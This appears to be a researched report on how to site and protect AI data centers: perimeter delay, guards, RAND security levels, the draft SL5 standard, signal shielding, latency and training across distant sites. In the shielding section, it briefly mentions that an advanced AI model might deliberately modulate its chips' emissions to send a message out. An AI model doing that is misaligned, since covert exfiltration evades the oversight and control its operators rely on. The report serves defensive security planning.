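Suppose a campus near a city has buildings close to its fence, and the police are 7 minutes away. An intruder needs 7 minutes 39 seconds, so the police arrive with 39 seconds to spare. A remote campus has the same fence and doors, plus a setback that takes two minutes to cross. That requires 366 metres of open ground on every side, which would triple the site of a campus 1,000 metres square from 100 hectares to 300. The intruder now needs 9 minutes 39 seconds, but the police take 15 minutes longer to get there and arrive more than 12 minutes too late. Both police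 times are assumptions, and an owner should ask the local force for real ones.

Making up those 15 minutes with open ground alone would take 2.7 kilometres on every side, or a site of about 42 square kilometres. Doors are a much cheaper way to delay an intruder. By the manual's figures, one hardened inner door adds as much delay as 366 to 732 metres of open ground. An intruder who could drive across the ground would also avoid most of the delay, so the site would need vehicle barriers.

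This delay counts only after a sensor or a person detects the intruder, according to the Department of Defense's *Electronic Security Systems* (2025). If the first sensor is a contact on the outer door, the intruder has already crossed the setback and broken through the door when the alarm sounds. That leaves about 6 minutes at either campus, so the remote campus's extra land adds no useful delay. The remote campus therefore needs sensors along its whole fence, which is 6.9 kilometres long, compared with 4 kilometres at the other campus.

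Real attacks and responses can take more or less time than average. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) describes a way to estimate the chance that responders interrupt an attack, simple enough for a programmable pocket calculator. It combines the chances of detecting the intruder and passing on the alarm with the delay and the response time. The next table applies the same idea to the two campuses. It assumes that fence sensors detect the intruder nine times out of ten, that the alarm always gets through, and that delays and response times vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 30 percent.

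| Campus | Average delay | Average response | Chance of stopping the attack in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near a city, police only | 7 min 39 s | 7 min | 52% |
| Remote, police only | 9 min 39 s | 22 min | 4% |
| Near a city, own guards | 7 min 39 s | 4 min | 83% |
| Remote, own guards | 9 min 39 s | 4 min | 87% |

The remote campus is nearly defenceless without its own guards. If both sites have guards, the extra 200 hectares raise the chance of a successful defence by only 4 percentage points. An owner who already has the land may as well use it, but guards and doors do more to protect the site.

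An intruder heading for the outdoor cooling yard has no doors to break through, so only the fence and the open ground slow them down before they reach the equipment. At the remote campus, this takes about 2 minutes 10 seconds, so guards who need 4 minutes to arrive may be too late to prevent damage. A wide setback helps protect outdoor equipment more than it helps protect the halls, but the owner would still need walls or cages around the equipment, or guards stationed nearby.

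### Guards on site

The guards must be able to stop an armed attacker, since at the remote campus they would be alone for the first 22 minutes. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, so keeping six guards on duty requires about 30. At an assumed $150,000 each, they would cost $4.5 million a year, which is little for a campus worth tens of billions. *Access Delay*, a chapter in a standard textbook on physical protection, notes that posting guards at every asset is usually infeasible, so even a well-guarded site needs barriers.

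American nuclear plants have their own armed guards. Bloomberg Government reports that some former officials, industry insiders and lawyers think data centers may need to move closer to that level of security.

A site with its own guards still needs the police to deal with a long siege, a large group or an attacker who escapes. Goldenberg (2026) argues in *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge* that police chiefs and sheriffs need the industry's support to plan, train and prepare for emergencies. The need is probably greatest in rural counties, where a sheriff may have only a few deputies on duty at night and no experience with a site this large.

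### What else remoteness gains and loses

Guards can notice an unfamiliar car more easily on a road that leads only to the campus than on a city street, where hundreds of strangers pass every day and nearly all have a good reason to be there. Flat, empty land also gives guards long views, and there are no offices or apartments next door from which someone could watch the gates for months.

These advantages are weaker while a campus is under construction, because strangers don't stand out among thousands of workers and constant deliveries. This period can last for years, since many campuses keep adding halls long after the first ones open.

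Empty land next to a remote site can also attract a neighbour who wants to spy on it, because the land is cheap and few people ask what a new building is for. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) reports that in 2024 the US government closed a Chinese-owned data facility in Wyoming because it was close to a nuclear missile base and officials worried about spying. The base's remote location had not prevented the facility from being set up nearby. An owner who relies on empty surroundings for security should buy the land, or at least find out who else could buy it.

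Remote areas have few specialists in high-voltage equipment, cooling or chip repair, so the owner has to bring them in, often for short periods, and the permanent staff may never get to know them. If staff and contractors live in the same camp or use the same few hotels and bars, a foreign intelligence officer looking for someone to recruit could meet many of them in one place, and a newcomer might overhear a lot about the site. Both would be harder in a large city, where the same people would be more spread out.

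The researchers are likely to stay in the city even if the data center is remote. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a group working on security standards for AI companies, said that getting leading engineers to move to the desert would be "extremely hard". Those who stayed would have to work over a network from offices without the campus's distance from strangers.

Those offices may hold secrets as valuable as those on the campus. Some algorithmic insights, meaning techniques or know-how that improve AI systems, can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). Moving the chips to a remote site does not protect insights that staff discuss or display in a San Francisco office.

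### Forcible and covert attacks need different layouts

NPSA recommends deterring, detecting and delaying attackers who use force, but building protection close to the asset to stop covert attackers. The approaches differ because the two kinds of attacker need different things to succeed.

An attacker who uses force accepts that guards will notice and tries to finish before they arrive. A visibly strong site may deter the attacker. If it doesn't, the owner wants to detect the attack as early as possible and then slow it down. Detection therefore belongs far from the asset, with barriers in between, and a site with more land around the asset has more room for both.

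A covert attacker usually fails if anyone notices, even afterwards, because the owner can then look for hidden devices, change passwords and keys, and investigate who was there. NPSA's model for covert attacks therefore concentrates on detection rather than delay. A spy who works at the campus passes the fence and guards every day, so only controls on a particular room or rack can detect wrongdoing. NPSA notes that protection close to the asset also helps against insiders.

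Distance clearly fits the first model better. Against covert attack, it helps only with spies who must stay outside, such as someone with a camera or radio receiver.

NPSA advises putting grilles on any vent, duct or waste-water pipe large enough for a person to get through, and mesh on smaller ducts that someone could use to pass material out of a secure area. An AI campus has a lot of cooling equipment, so it may have many such openings. The rooms where outside networks connect to the data center's own are also part of the boundary, even when they are deep inside the building.

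### How thieves could get at model weights

RAND (2024) studied how attackers might steal the weights of advanced AI models, drawing partly on interviews with 32 experts. It lists 38 methods in nine categories. The table groups the methods by how distance from the public could affect them. This grouping is an inference, because RAND did not sort the methods by location.

| Route to the weights | Number of methods | Does distance help? |
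|---|---|---|
| Hacking, stolen passwords, flaws in access control or in the AI software | 20 | No |
| Eavesdropping, leaked signals, reaching isolated networks | 3 | Partly |
| Physical access, from hidden devices to an armed break-in | 7 | Partly, if guards can respond |
| Tampering with suppliers' products or services | 3 | No |
| Bribery, extortion, planting an employee | 5 | Little, and housing staff together could make it worse |

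Distance has no obvious effect on 23 of the 38 methods, and it affects only some of the other 15. The count doesn't measure risk, since some methods are much more likely than others. But RAND warns that extra spending on one category does not make up for gaps in another, so a model behind a strong perimeter is still weakly protected if the owner's password rules are careless.

Weights are also easy to carry. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A search at the door of the computer hall is more likely to find the drive than a patrol half a kilometre away.

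### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines its levels by the attackers that a system should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers | Physical protection for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | The normal security of a cloud provider's data center |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Guards, entry for authorised people only, a log of visitors |
| SL3 | Cybercrime gangs, terrorists and insiders | Guards or locks at all times, frequent sweeps for intruders and hidden devices |
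| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | More guards, a log of all access, a ban on devices near the equipment |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Many more guards, supervision of everyone who enters, strict inspection of devices |

Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. RAND's overview of the levels gives no distance from a road or fence, but it calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. An owner might count a guarded perimeter as one layer, but widening it would not add another.

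In 2024, RAND said that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. The experts disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought SL3's measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

In May 2025, Thiergart informally guessed that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that the most advanced were perhaps starting on parts of SL4. The guess is now a year and a half old, and companies don't publish their levels.

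### What the SL5 Standard asks of a building

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that Thiergart helps lead, has started to turn RAND's highest security level, SL5, into detailed requirements. It wants AI companies to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March as a preliminary draft, version 0.1, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, including constructing buildings.

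The draft borrows from Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the American rules for rooms where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. Any system with network access to the protected models must be in a "Red Zone", an enclosure with continuous walls, floor and ceiling. It can have windows only where a safety code requires them. People enter through a small space between two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind someone else.

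The response to an alarm must come within 5 minutes if the protected material is stored in the open, or within 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers whenever the room is empty. A hall full of running servers looks more like open storage, although the draft doesn't specify which limit applies to it. In the earlier example, police would reach the campus near the city in 7 minutes, which meets only the 15-minute limit. Police responding to the remote campus would miss both limits. If the 5-minute limit applies, most campuses would need guards on site wherever they are.

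Staffing could be harder at a remote site. Only people with the highest of five clearance levels may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people have to be present at all times. Everyone else, including the chip supplier's repair staff, needs a continuous escort. Keeping two people there around the clock takes about ten employees, not counting escorts, and the owner has to check each of them again every 13 months. The clearance is a private scheme, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that companies can vet people well enough for SL5 without the government's help.

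Under the draft, the protected network can extend to other locations, such as offices in San Francisco, but each one has to meet the same physical requirements.

The draft covers location only briefly. It describes layers such as perimeter fences, access control and controlled areas around Red Zones, which make early detection of an intruder more likely, and adds that these considerations "should inform site selection and building layout". The document gives no standoff distance, so an owner can't use it to decide between 50 metres and 500, and would have to work that out from a design basis threat.

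### Leaking radio signals and controlled areas

Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals, and a sensitive receiver can sometimes recover information from them. TEMPEST is the US government's name for studying and preventing these leaks. The SL5 draft requires shielding around Red Zones to keep the signals in, and separate power conditioning so that nobody can learn anything from changes on the power line. It also bans wireless devices. Thiergart and colleagues mention an unusual reason for shielding, which is that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its chips' emissions to send a message out.

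Distance weakens these signals too. In open air, their power falls roughly with the square of the distance, so a receiver 200 metres away picks up about a hundredth of the power it would at 20 metres, a reduction of 20 decibels. If the owner controls the land for 200 metres around a hall, and can find and remove any receiver on it, the shielding can provide 20 decibels less reduction than if a receiver could get within 20 metres. NATO likewise grades equipment by whether a listener could get within about 1, 20 or 100 metres.

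A controlled area can't replace all the shielding, though. For racks that handle the protected models, the draft specifies a reduction of 100 decibels, which means cutting signal power to one ten-billionth. To achieve that through distance alone, the distance would have to increase 100,000 times, for example from 20 metres to 2,000 kilometres. Signals can also travel along cables and pipes out of the building without spreading out, so the cables and pipes need filters however much land the owner has.

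The operator has to control who and what enters the area. A public footpath through it would prevent that, and so would a contractors' car park next to the hall, where someone could leave a receiver in a parked van. On a campus still under construction, the controlled area might have to stop well short of the fence.

How much shielding an owner could save is still undecided, because the draft lists the TEMPEST classification of Red Zones and the reduction required for racks as open questions. Experts also disagree about the threat, and RAND found especially varied opinions about attacks that use leaked signals. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that ordinary data center standards rarely recommend sufficient protection against such leaks outside classified settings. Since shielding is hard to add to a finished building, an owner who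 is unsure could at least keep the land around the halls clear while the rules develop.

### Do insiders and hackers make distance pointless?

Most ways to steal a model don't involve physically breaking into the site. Thiergart gives the example of a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents about chip design. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, and the British guidance *Data Centre Security* tells owners to assume that a cyber compromise is inevitable. A sceptic could reasonably say that spending on vetting and network security would do more good than spending on land.

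Shared buildings strengthen the sceptic's case. In a colocation data center, several companies rent space under one roof. Shah and Feldman write that this model accounts for more than 90 percent of public data centers and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. A rival's servers may be one rack away, and short-term contractors regularly swap equipment. A spy could get close to an AI company's servers even if the building had a kilometre of empty desert around it, so being the only tenant would protect the company more than the remote location does.

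The best reply is that physical protection matters more as the other routes close. The SL5 draft would cut the protected network off from the internet and use hardware to limit how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights. At a limit of 1 megabyte per second, for example, copying a 2-terabyte model would take 23 days. An attacker facing that limit has more reason to break in or recruit someone on the staff, and a well-guarded site at least makes the break-in harder. The argument is weaker for a company whose network is still easy to enter, because attackers don't need to go near the building.

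Timing is another reason to spend on land. RAND generally recommends implementing one security level well before paying for the next, but it makes an exception for measures that take too long to postpone. Choosing a site is harder to put off than tightening passwords, because a company probably can't move a finished campus away from an apartment block that overlooks it. A sensible owner would therefore choose a site with room for guards and a controlled perimeter, then spend most of the remaining security budget on people, networks and the rooms that hold the weights.

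### A campus can't be hidden, but its details can

A gigawatt campus covers hundreds of hectares, and its substation and rows of outdoor cooling units are easy to recognise in commercial satellite images. A campus in the desert is easier to spot because there is nothing else around it. Permits, power contracts and local news also reveal its location, usually before construction starts.

Camouflage would achieve little, so the owner should assume that any serious attacker has good overhead images of the site that show where every large transformer is.

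An attacker usually needs to know more than a site's location. According to NPSA, attackers plan carefully because they may not get a second chance, and they gather information through "hostile reconnaissance". Owners can make that information hard to get and make people who come looking for it feel likely to be caught. Staff who can recognise suspicious behaviour are a cheap form of detection. NPSA also suggests involving the communications team, since what a company publishes about its security can deter an attacker or help one plan.

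Remoteness helps against intrusion and spying that must be done in person, because someone who parks outside an isolated gate three times in a week attracts attention. Remoteness helps less against a small drone flown from a few kilometres away, and not at all against a satellite.

Much of what happens under the roofs can stay confidential:

- which halls hold model weights, and where in the building they are
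- the number of guards, their shifts and how quickly they can respond
- the coverage of cameras and sensors
- the routes of power and fibre inside the site
- the strength of walls and doors, and the design basis threat behind them

Secrecy about a data center's layout and security has to start before construction. NPSA advises owners to talk to planning officials early so that sensitive drawings aren't published on public planning websites, and to share design details only with people who need them. Customers choosing a data center can see its security arrangements under a non-disclosure agreement. Thousands of contractors will still see parts of the site as they build it, so it is best to decide the most sensitive details late, such as which hall will hold the model weights, and to tell few people.

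## How far can AI computing be from its users, and can it be split between distant sites?

An AI campus can serve most users from thousands of kilometres away, because signals usually take much less time to travel that far than the model takes to begin its answer. Companies can also train one model at sites 1,000 kilometres apart if they build very fast links or let the sites exchange results less often. An owner with several sites is much less likely to lose all its computing at once, but each site that holds the model weights is another place where thieves could steal them.

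### How much delay distance adds

Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in empty space, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. A request has to reach the campus and the answer has to come back, so distance adds a delay of

t = 2d / 200

where d is the length of the fibre in kilometres and t is in milliseconds. Each 100 kilometres adds 1 millisecond. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) gives a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds between two data centers joined by 83 kilometres of fibre, close to the 0.83 that the formula predicts. Fibre rarely runs in a straight line, so a campus 1,000 kilometres away on the map may be 1,300 or 1,500 kilometres away by cable.

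Most models take far longer than that to start answering. In November 2026, the two shortest waits in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* were 0.19 and 0.44 seconds, both for small models. AIMultiple tested older and mostly larger models and found waits from 0.4 seconds for Mistral Large to 7.5 seconds for DeepSeek V3.2. Claude 4.5 Sonnet took about 2 seconds on one task.

| Length of fibre | Added delay | Increase on a 0.19-second wait | Increase on a 2-second wait |
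|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 1 ms | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 km | 10 ms | 5% | 0.5% |
| 3,000 km | 30 ms | 16% | 1.5% |
| 10,000 km | 100 ms | 53% | 5% |

This delay occurs only once in a long answer, because the words arrive in a continuous stream, but it recurs at every exchange when an AI agent repeatedly reads files on the user's computer. With a campus 3,000 kilometres away, 200 exchanges would add 6 seconds, which matters little in a job that takes several minutes.

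Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, argues that inference has to stay close to users to meet latency requirements. This is true of some uses, such as voice. People in conversation usually leave about 200 milliseconds between turns, and sending data to and from a voice assistant 10,000 kilometres away would take half of that. Within the same continent it would take perhaps 30 milliseconds, so there is still a wide choice of sites for voice assistants.

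Financial trading and robot control require much shorter delays. Some trading firms compete over microseconds, and each kilometre of fibre adds 10 microseconds to a round trip, so they put their computers in the same building as the exchange. A controller that corrects a robot's balance 500 times a second has 2 milliseconds for each correction, and the round trip to a computer 200 kilometres away would take all of that time. The controller therefore has to be on the robot or very close to it, though a distant model can still decide what the robot should do next. These uses need small, fast computers nearby, so the gigawatt campus can be somewhere else.

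### Why the chips have to be close together

Distance between chips is a harder problem than distance from users. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that during training, each chip works on a slice of the data and shares its results with all the others before they update the model together. If one connection is slow, the other chips sit idle. Microsoft built its Fairwater data centers on two floors partly to bring the chips closer together.

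How far apart the chips in a training run can be depends on how engineers divide the work. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains models on more than 100,000 chips in several buildings. A model consists of layers, which process the data one after another.

| What the chips divide between them | How they exchange data | How far apart Meta puts them |
|---|---|---|
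| The work inside a layer | Constantly, with high bandwidth and little delay | Within one zone of a building |
| Groups of layers | Each time a small batch of data moves to the next group | In different zones |
| The training data | Mostly in the background, while the chips calculate | In different buildings |

Suppose one pass through a model needs 400 exchanges of data inside its layers, and each must finish before the next begins. If each exchange takes 25 microseconds, all 400 take 10 milliseconds. Between sites 1,000 kilometres apart, each exchange takes at least 5 milliseconds, so all 400 take at least 2 seconds. If the sites instead exchanged data only once, at the end of the pass, that could add as little as 5 milliseconds.

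Meta's arrangement sends only 11.3 percent of traffic between buildings. Cruzes rates training as the least portable kind of AI work because the chips must stay synchronised. That is right for exchanges within a layer of a model, but sites that divide only the training data can be much farther apart.

### Two ways to train across distant sites

A company can train a model across distant sites and still exchange results after every step if it builds links large enough to carry them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run at 23 sites, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The model has 72 trillion parameters, and the sites process a batch of data about every 5 seconds. Epoch AI allows 250 milliseconds for each exchange, or 5 percent of the processing time, which would add at most 5 days to a 100-day run.

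The signal takes 24 milliseconds to cover the whole network. At two bytes per parameter, the update is about 1.15 petabits (1.15 million gigabits), which takes another 192 milliseconds to send at Epoch AI's proposed 6 petabits per second. The total is about 220 milliseconds, just inside the limit. Distance accounts for about a tenth of that, and the size of the update accounts for the rest. The proposed bandwidth is about 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the network would add less than 1 percent to the cost of building the data centers.

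Sites can instead exchange results less often. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps and then sends only the overall change in its weights. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in pieces at different times, so the link carries a steady flow instead of bursts. In both versions, the sites must still wait for the slowest one.

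Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed that wait in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. A central program collects updates from whichever groups of chips are ready, after a short grace period for late ones. It gives more weight to groups that have processed more data, then sends the merged result back. The groups keep training in the meantime.

The next table estimates the bandwidth each site would need in each direction to train a trillion-parameter model with 5-second training steps. The second and third rows use the interval from Google's experiments, in which each piece of the model was exchanged once every 24 steps.

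| Method | Size of update | Time to send it | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, 16 bits per parameter | 16 terabits | 0.25 seconds | 64,000 Gbps |
| Every 24 steps, 16 bits per parameter | 16 terabits | 2 minutes | 133 Gbps |
| Every 24 steps, 5 bits per parameter | 5 terabits | 2 minutes | 42 Gbps |

The 5-bit row is based on *A Link Budget for Learning* (2026), in which Reddy simulated training over long fibre links. At 1,000 kilometres, sending 5 bits per value instead of 16 tripled the number of updates a link could carry. Training also tolerated missing 2 percent of the exchanges. Two percent of a year is about a week, while the usual availability target for such links, 99.999 percent, allows about 5 minutes of downtime a year.

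If the same is true of large models, a training run could survive a cut cable. But Reddy measured these tolerances on a tiny model with 22,000 parameters. When sites missed between a fifth and a quarter of the exchanges, the model's error rose by about 7 percent with short outages and 16 percent with long ones.

### Systems that already link distant sites

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google used the method to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. This was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation. In a separate comparison, models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 64.1 percent on benchmarks, against 64.4 percent with conventional training. The published quality comparisons stop at 9 billion parameters, so they don't show how well the method works for the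 largest models.

NVIDIA has shown that frequent exchanges between sites can also work over a long distance. It trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two sites about 1,000 kilometres apart at more than 96 percent of single-site speed.

Microsoft has linked its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which, according to GeekWire, are roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometres) apart. The Atlanta site opened in October 2025. Microsoft has laid or repurposed 120,000 miles of fibre for the network and says the sites can work together on one training job. It has not said how fast such a job runs compared with one at a single site.

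Smaller companies can now rent something similar. In October 2026, WhiteFiber began selling access to two data centers that work as one cluster (Lagonsin, 2026, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*). These are the sites in WEKA's latency figure, 83 kilometres apart. The link between them carries 136 terabits per second, about twice the highest bandwidth requirement in the table.

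Land, power and cooling seem to be the reasons for these projects, rather than security. Microsoft says it built the second site so far away because of land and power, and Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers*, describes the same pressure across the industry. Li and colleagues say that power, the grid and cooling determine the distances between Meta's buildings. A company that wants to use the same arrangement for protection has to check whether one event could still reach all the sites.

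Training could in theory be spread over thousands of computers on the ordinary internet. Epoch AI found that this kind of training is growing about 20-fold a year, but thinks its developers are unlikely to gather as much computing power as the leading companies this decade.

### How far apart are availability zones?

Amazon says its availability zones are many kilometres apart but all within 100 kilometres of each other, and Microsoft's cloud uses similar distances.

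The upper limit on distance comes mostly from latency. A bank's database may need to save each change in two zones before it confirms a payment. This adds 1 millisecond to each change if the zones are 100 kilometres apart, and 10 milliseconds if they are 1,000 kilometres apart. For a thousand changes made one after another, the total delay would grow from 1 second to 10. Over longer distances, companies usually let the second copy lag slightly and accept that a disaster could destroy the most recent changes.

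A separation of a few tens of kilometres is enough to keep a fire, a truck bomb or a crashed aircraft from affecting two zones. It is much less useful against one-way attack drones, which can fly more than ten times the maximum distance between zones. The strikes in the Gulf damaged two zones of the same region within about a day. Protection from such attacks requires another region, usually hundreds or thousands of kilometres away.

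### Does splitting a campus reduce the risk?

Suppose a company has a 1 percent chance each year of losing any given site. If all its chips are at one site, it loses 1 percent of its capacity a year on average. If it splits them equally among four sites, it is about four times as likely to lose a site, but each loss is a quarter as large, so the average loss is still 1 percent a year.

Splitting computing among four sites makes losing all of it much less likely if the risks to the sites are independent. If each site has a 1 percent chance of being lost in a year, the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9 percent, and the chance of losing all four is 0.01⁴, or 1 in 100 million.

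War means the sites' risks are not independent, because one enemy may attack all the sites in the same year. Suppose half of each site's risk comes from a war that has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year, and that each site has a 50 percent chance of surviving it. Each site's total risk is still 1 percent a year, but the chance of losing several together is much higher than if their risks were independent.

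| Yearly outcome | One site | Four sites, independent risks | Four sites, half the risk from war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss of capacity | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of losing something | 1% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Chance of losing at least half | 1% | 0.06% | 0.7% |
| Chance of losing everything | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,600 |

With the risk of war included, the company is about 60,000 times as likely to lose all four sites as the simple calculation suggests, but still only a sixteenth as likely to lose everything as a company with one site. A more capable enemy would shrink that advantage. If each site had only a 10 percent chance of surviving a war, and war were rarer so that each site's yearly risk stayed at 1 percent, the yearly chance of losing all four would be about 1 in 270.

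The owner can reduce the shared risk by choosing sites that aren't all within easy reach of the same enemy. Four sites 80 kilometres apart would all be within range of the same drones. Spacing them 1,000 kilometres apart might put some out of the drones' range, although long-range missiles could still reach them all.

The surviving sites must also be able to continue the run. If training needs all four sites at every step, losing any one stops it, so splitting raises the yearly chance of a stoppage from 1 percent to 3.9 percent. The company could restart from a saved copy at the other three sites, but the rest of the run would take a third longer.

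Decoupled DiLoCo avoids the stoppage. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, or about one failure every 26 seconds across the system. With the chips in eight independent groups, the system spent 88 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for conventional training that could drop failed chips and continue. In Google's tests, training also continued after whole groups dropped out, and those groups later rejoined.

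Those failures were random and temporary, while an attack could disable a site for months. An owner would also need to keep copies of the central program and the merged model at more than one site. Otherwise, a strike on the building that holds them could still stop training at every site.

Inference is easier to move. If one site fails, the company can redirect its users' requests to another, and an extra 3,000 kilometres adds only 30 milliseconds of delay. The other site needs enough spare chips to take the load, and Yandex had difficulty with this after losing several data centers.

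Splitting also makes ground security more expensive. Four square sites need twice as much fence as one square site with the same total area, and keeping six guards on duty around the clock at each takes about 120 people instead of 30. The links between sites need protection too. Fencing 1,000 kilometres of cable isn't feasible, so the practical defence is a second cable on a separate route.

### More sites give thieves more chances

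Splitting a campus does not limit the harm from theft, because a thief who copies the weights at one site has the whole model. By comparison, an attacker who destroys one of four sites removes a quarter of the capacity. If each site had an independent 1 percent chance of theft a year, using four sites instead of one would raise the annual chance of at least one theft to 3.9 percent.

In DiLoCo, every site holds a complete copy of the model. A company could instead give each site only some of the layers, so a thief at one site would get only part of the model. Li and colleagues found that splitting the layers generally tolerates distance less well than splitting the data, although it can work better for models built from many specialised parts.

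The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues would require all systems with direct access to the protected weights to be inside "Weight Enclaves", each within a single facility. A company could have enclaves at several facilities but could not connect them directly by network. Any transfer that exceeded an enclave's limit on outgoing data would have to travel on encrypted physical media, such as drives carried by a courier.

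This rule conflicts with splitting a training run between sites. At the limit of 1 megabyte per second from the earlier example, an update for a trillion-parameter model would take more than a week to leave the enclave, even at 5 bits per parameter. The method in the bandwidth table sends an update every two minutes.

A courier carrying a full 2-terabyte update once a day would be faster, averaging 185 megabits per second. But at 5 seconds per step, each site would train for 17,280 steps between deliveries, compared with 24 in Google's experiments, and the sites' copies of the model might drift too far apart to merge well.

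Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across sites may be infeasible under their rule. They speculate that daily deliveries might work for reinforcement learning, for example, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. They list the rule as an open question because they aren't sure whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand attacks by the most capable states. For other connections between facilities, the draft allows a network link if it passes through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data.

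The rule interferes much less with running a finished model at several sites. Each enclave needs one delivery of drives for each new version and can then answer requests on its own. It still needs full physical protection because it holds a complete copy of the weights.

A company can also protect a training run without training at a second site. A courier can take an encrypted copy of the run's saved state to a distant vault every day. If the campus were destroyed, the company would then lose at most about a day or two of progress, plus the time needed to find other chips. The vault needs no AI chips and very little power, and few people need access to it, so it is far easier to guard than a second campus.

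One well-guarded campus with a distant vault is probably better where theft is a greater danger than destruction, as NPSA judges it to be for data centers in Britain. A company within range of a hostile state has a stronger reason to spread its chips over several regions, even though it must then guard the weights in each one.

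## Which country, and whose land, is safest for an AI campus?

The safest place for a company's most valuable AI models is probably deep inside a large country that hostile states are afraid to attack and whose government the company trusts. For American companies, that usually means the United States. A campus in the Gulf is within range of Iran's weapons and depends on the host government for air defence, though it can offer power, money and quick permits. US federal land can add a wide buffer and sometimes federal guards, although the government promotes such sites mainly for their power, land and speed.

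### The case for and against building abroad

A large data center can wait years for a grid connection in parts of the United States. Some states are considering a halt to new construction, and some counties have already imposed one. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) contrasts this with countries that offer plentiful energy, simple permits and subsidies. Gulf governments also invest in AI companies through their sovereign wealth funds. But Brookings notes that the United States still connects new sites to power faster than most countries, so going abroad doesn't always save time.

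Brookings adds that data centers near users can respond faster. For most uses this is a weak reason to build in the Gulf, because distance adds little delay.

A campus abroad has to obey local law, and the host government may be able to make the company running it hand over data or change how it operates. In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), national security adviser Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan controls G42, the company leading the country's largest AI project. The UAE has a strong reason not to abuse this position, because it agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for advanced American chips and could lose the supply. A company that keeps model weights there has to trust that this incentive will last for the life of the campus.

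The host country also gains bargaining power, because a company can't easily move a finished campus. Brookings compares this to the world's dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips, though it calls the comparison imperfect. If enough American computing ends up in one region, the United States may feel obliged to defend it. No agreement with a host government can guarantee a site's physical safety. Brookings doubts that jammers, air defences and stronger buildings would reliably stop a long campaign of cheap drones.

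Brookings, whose project has funding from Google's philanthropic arm, says the useful question is which work can go to which country. It doesn't conclude that companies should stay at home, and it plans further papers on how likely each threat is. A cautious company could train its newest models at home and use foreign sites to run older or smaller ones, so that a thief abroad would get a less valuable model.

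### The Abu Dhabi campus after the strikes

The American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of the UAE campus in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described a 5-gigawatt site, beginning with a 1-gigawatt data center. This first phase, Stargate UAE, costs about $30 billion and is named after the joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank.

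In April 2026, a month after drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops and that Iran targeted during the war, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

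Later threats covered the whole region. In October, Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened US tech assets in an interview that the state broadcaster PressTV published as *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets* (2026). He repeated the threat to CNN on 30 November. "The heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet," he said (Cook, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*, 2026). According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East*, he meant data centers that American companies are still building.

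Iran has threatened to act only if the United States attacks again, so the threats are partly meant to prevent another attack. Andreas Krieg, a security researcher at King's College London, thinks Iran also hopes to persuade the Emirati, Saudi and Qatari governments to restrain the United States. He expects the threats to change what AI investment costs and where it goes, but not to end the Gulf's technology plans, according to the Chinese newspaper Global Times. The owner of a Gulf campus can't influence whether the United States attacks again, because that is up to the American and Iranian governments.

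Soon after the first strikes, the UAE started reviewing its plans for a 26-square-kilometre campus in Abu Dhabi. In September, four people told Reuters that the campus would now probably become a network of data centers around the country. Officials were considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete, extra power and cooling, and air defences including interceptors and jammers. The first phase would stay where it is, with some added protection. G42 said work was going ahead as planned and that it reviews the details continually.

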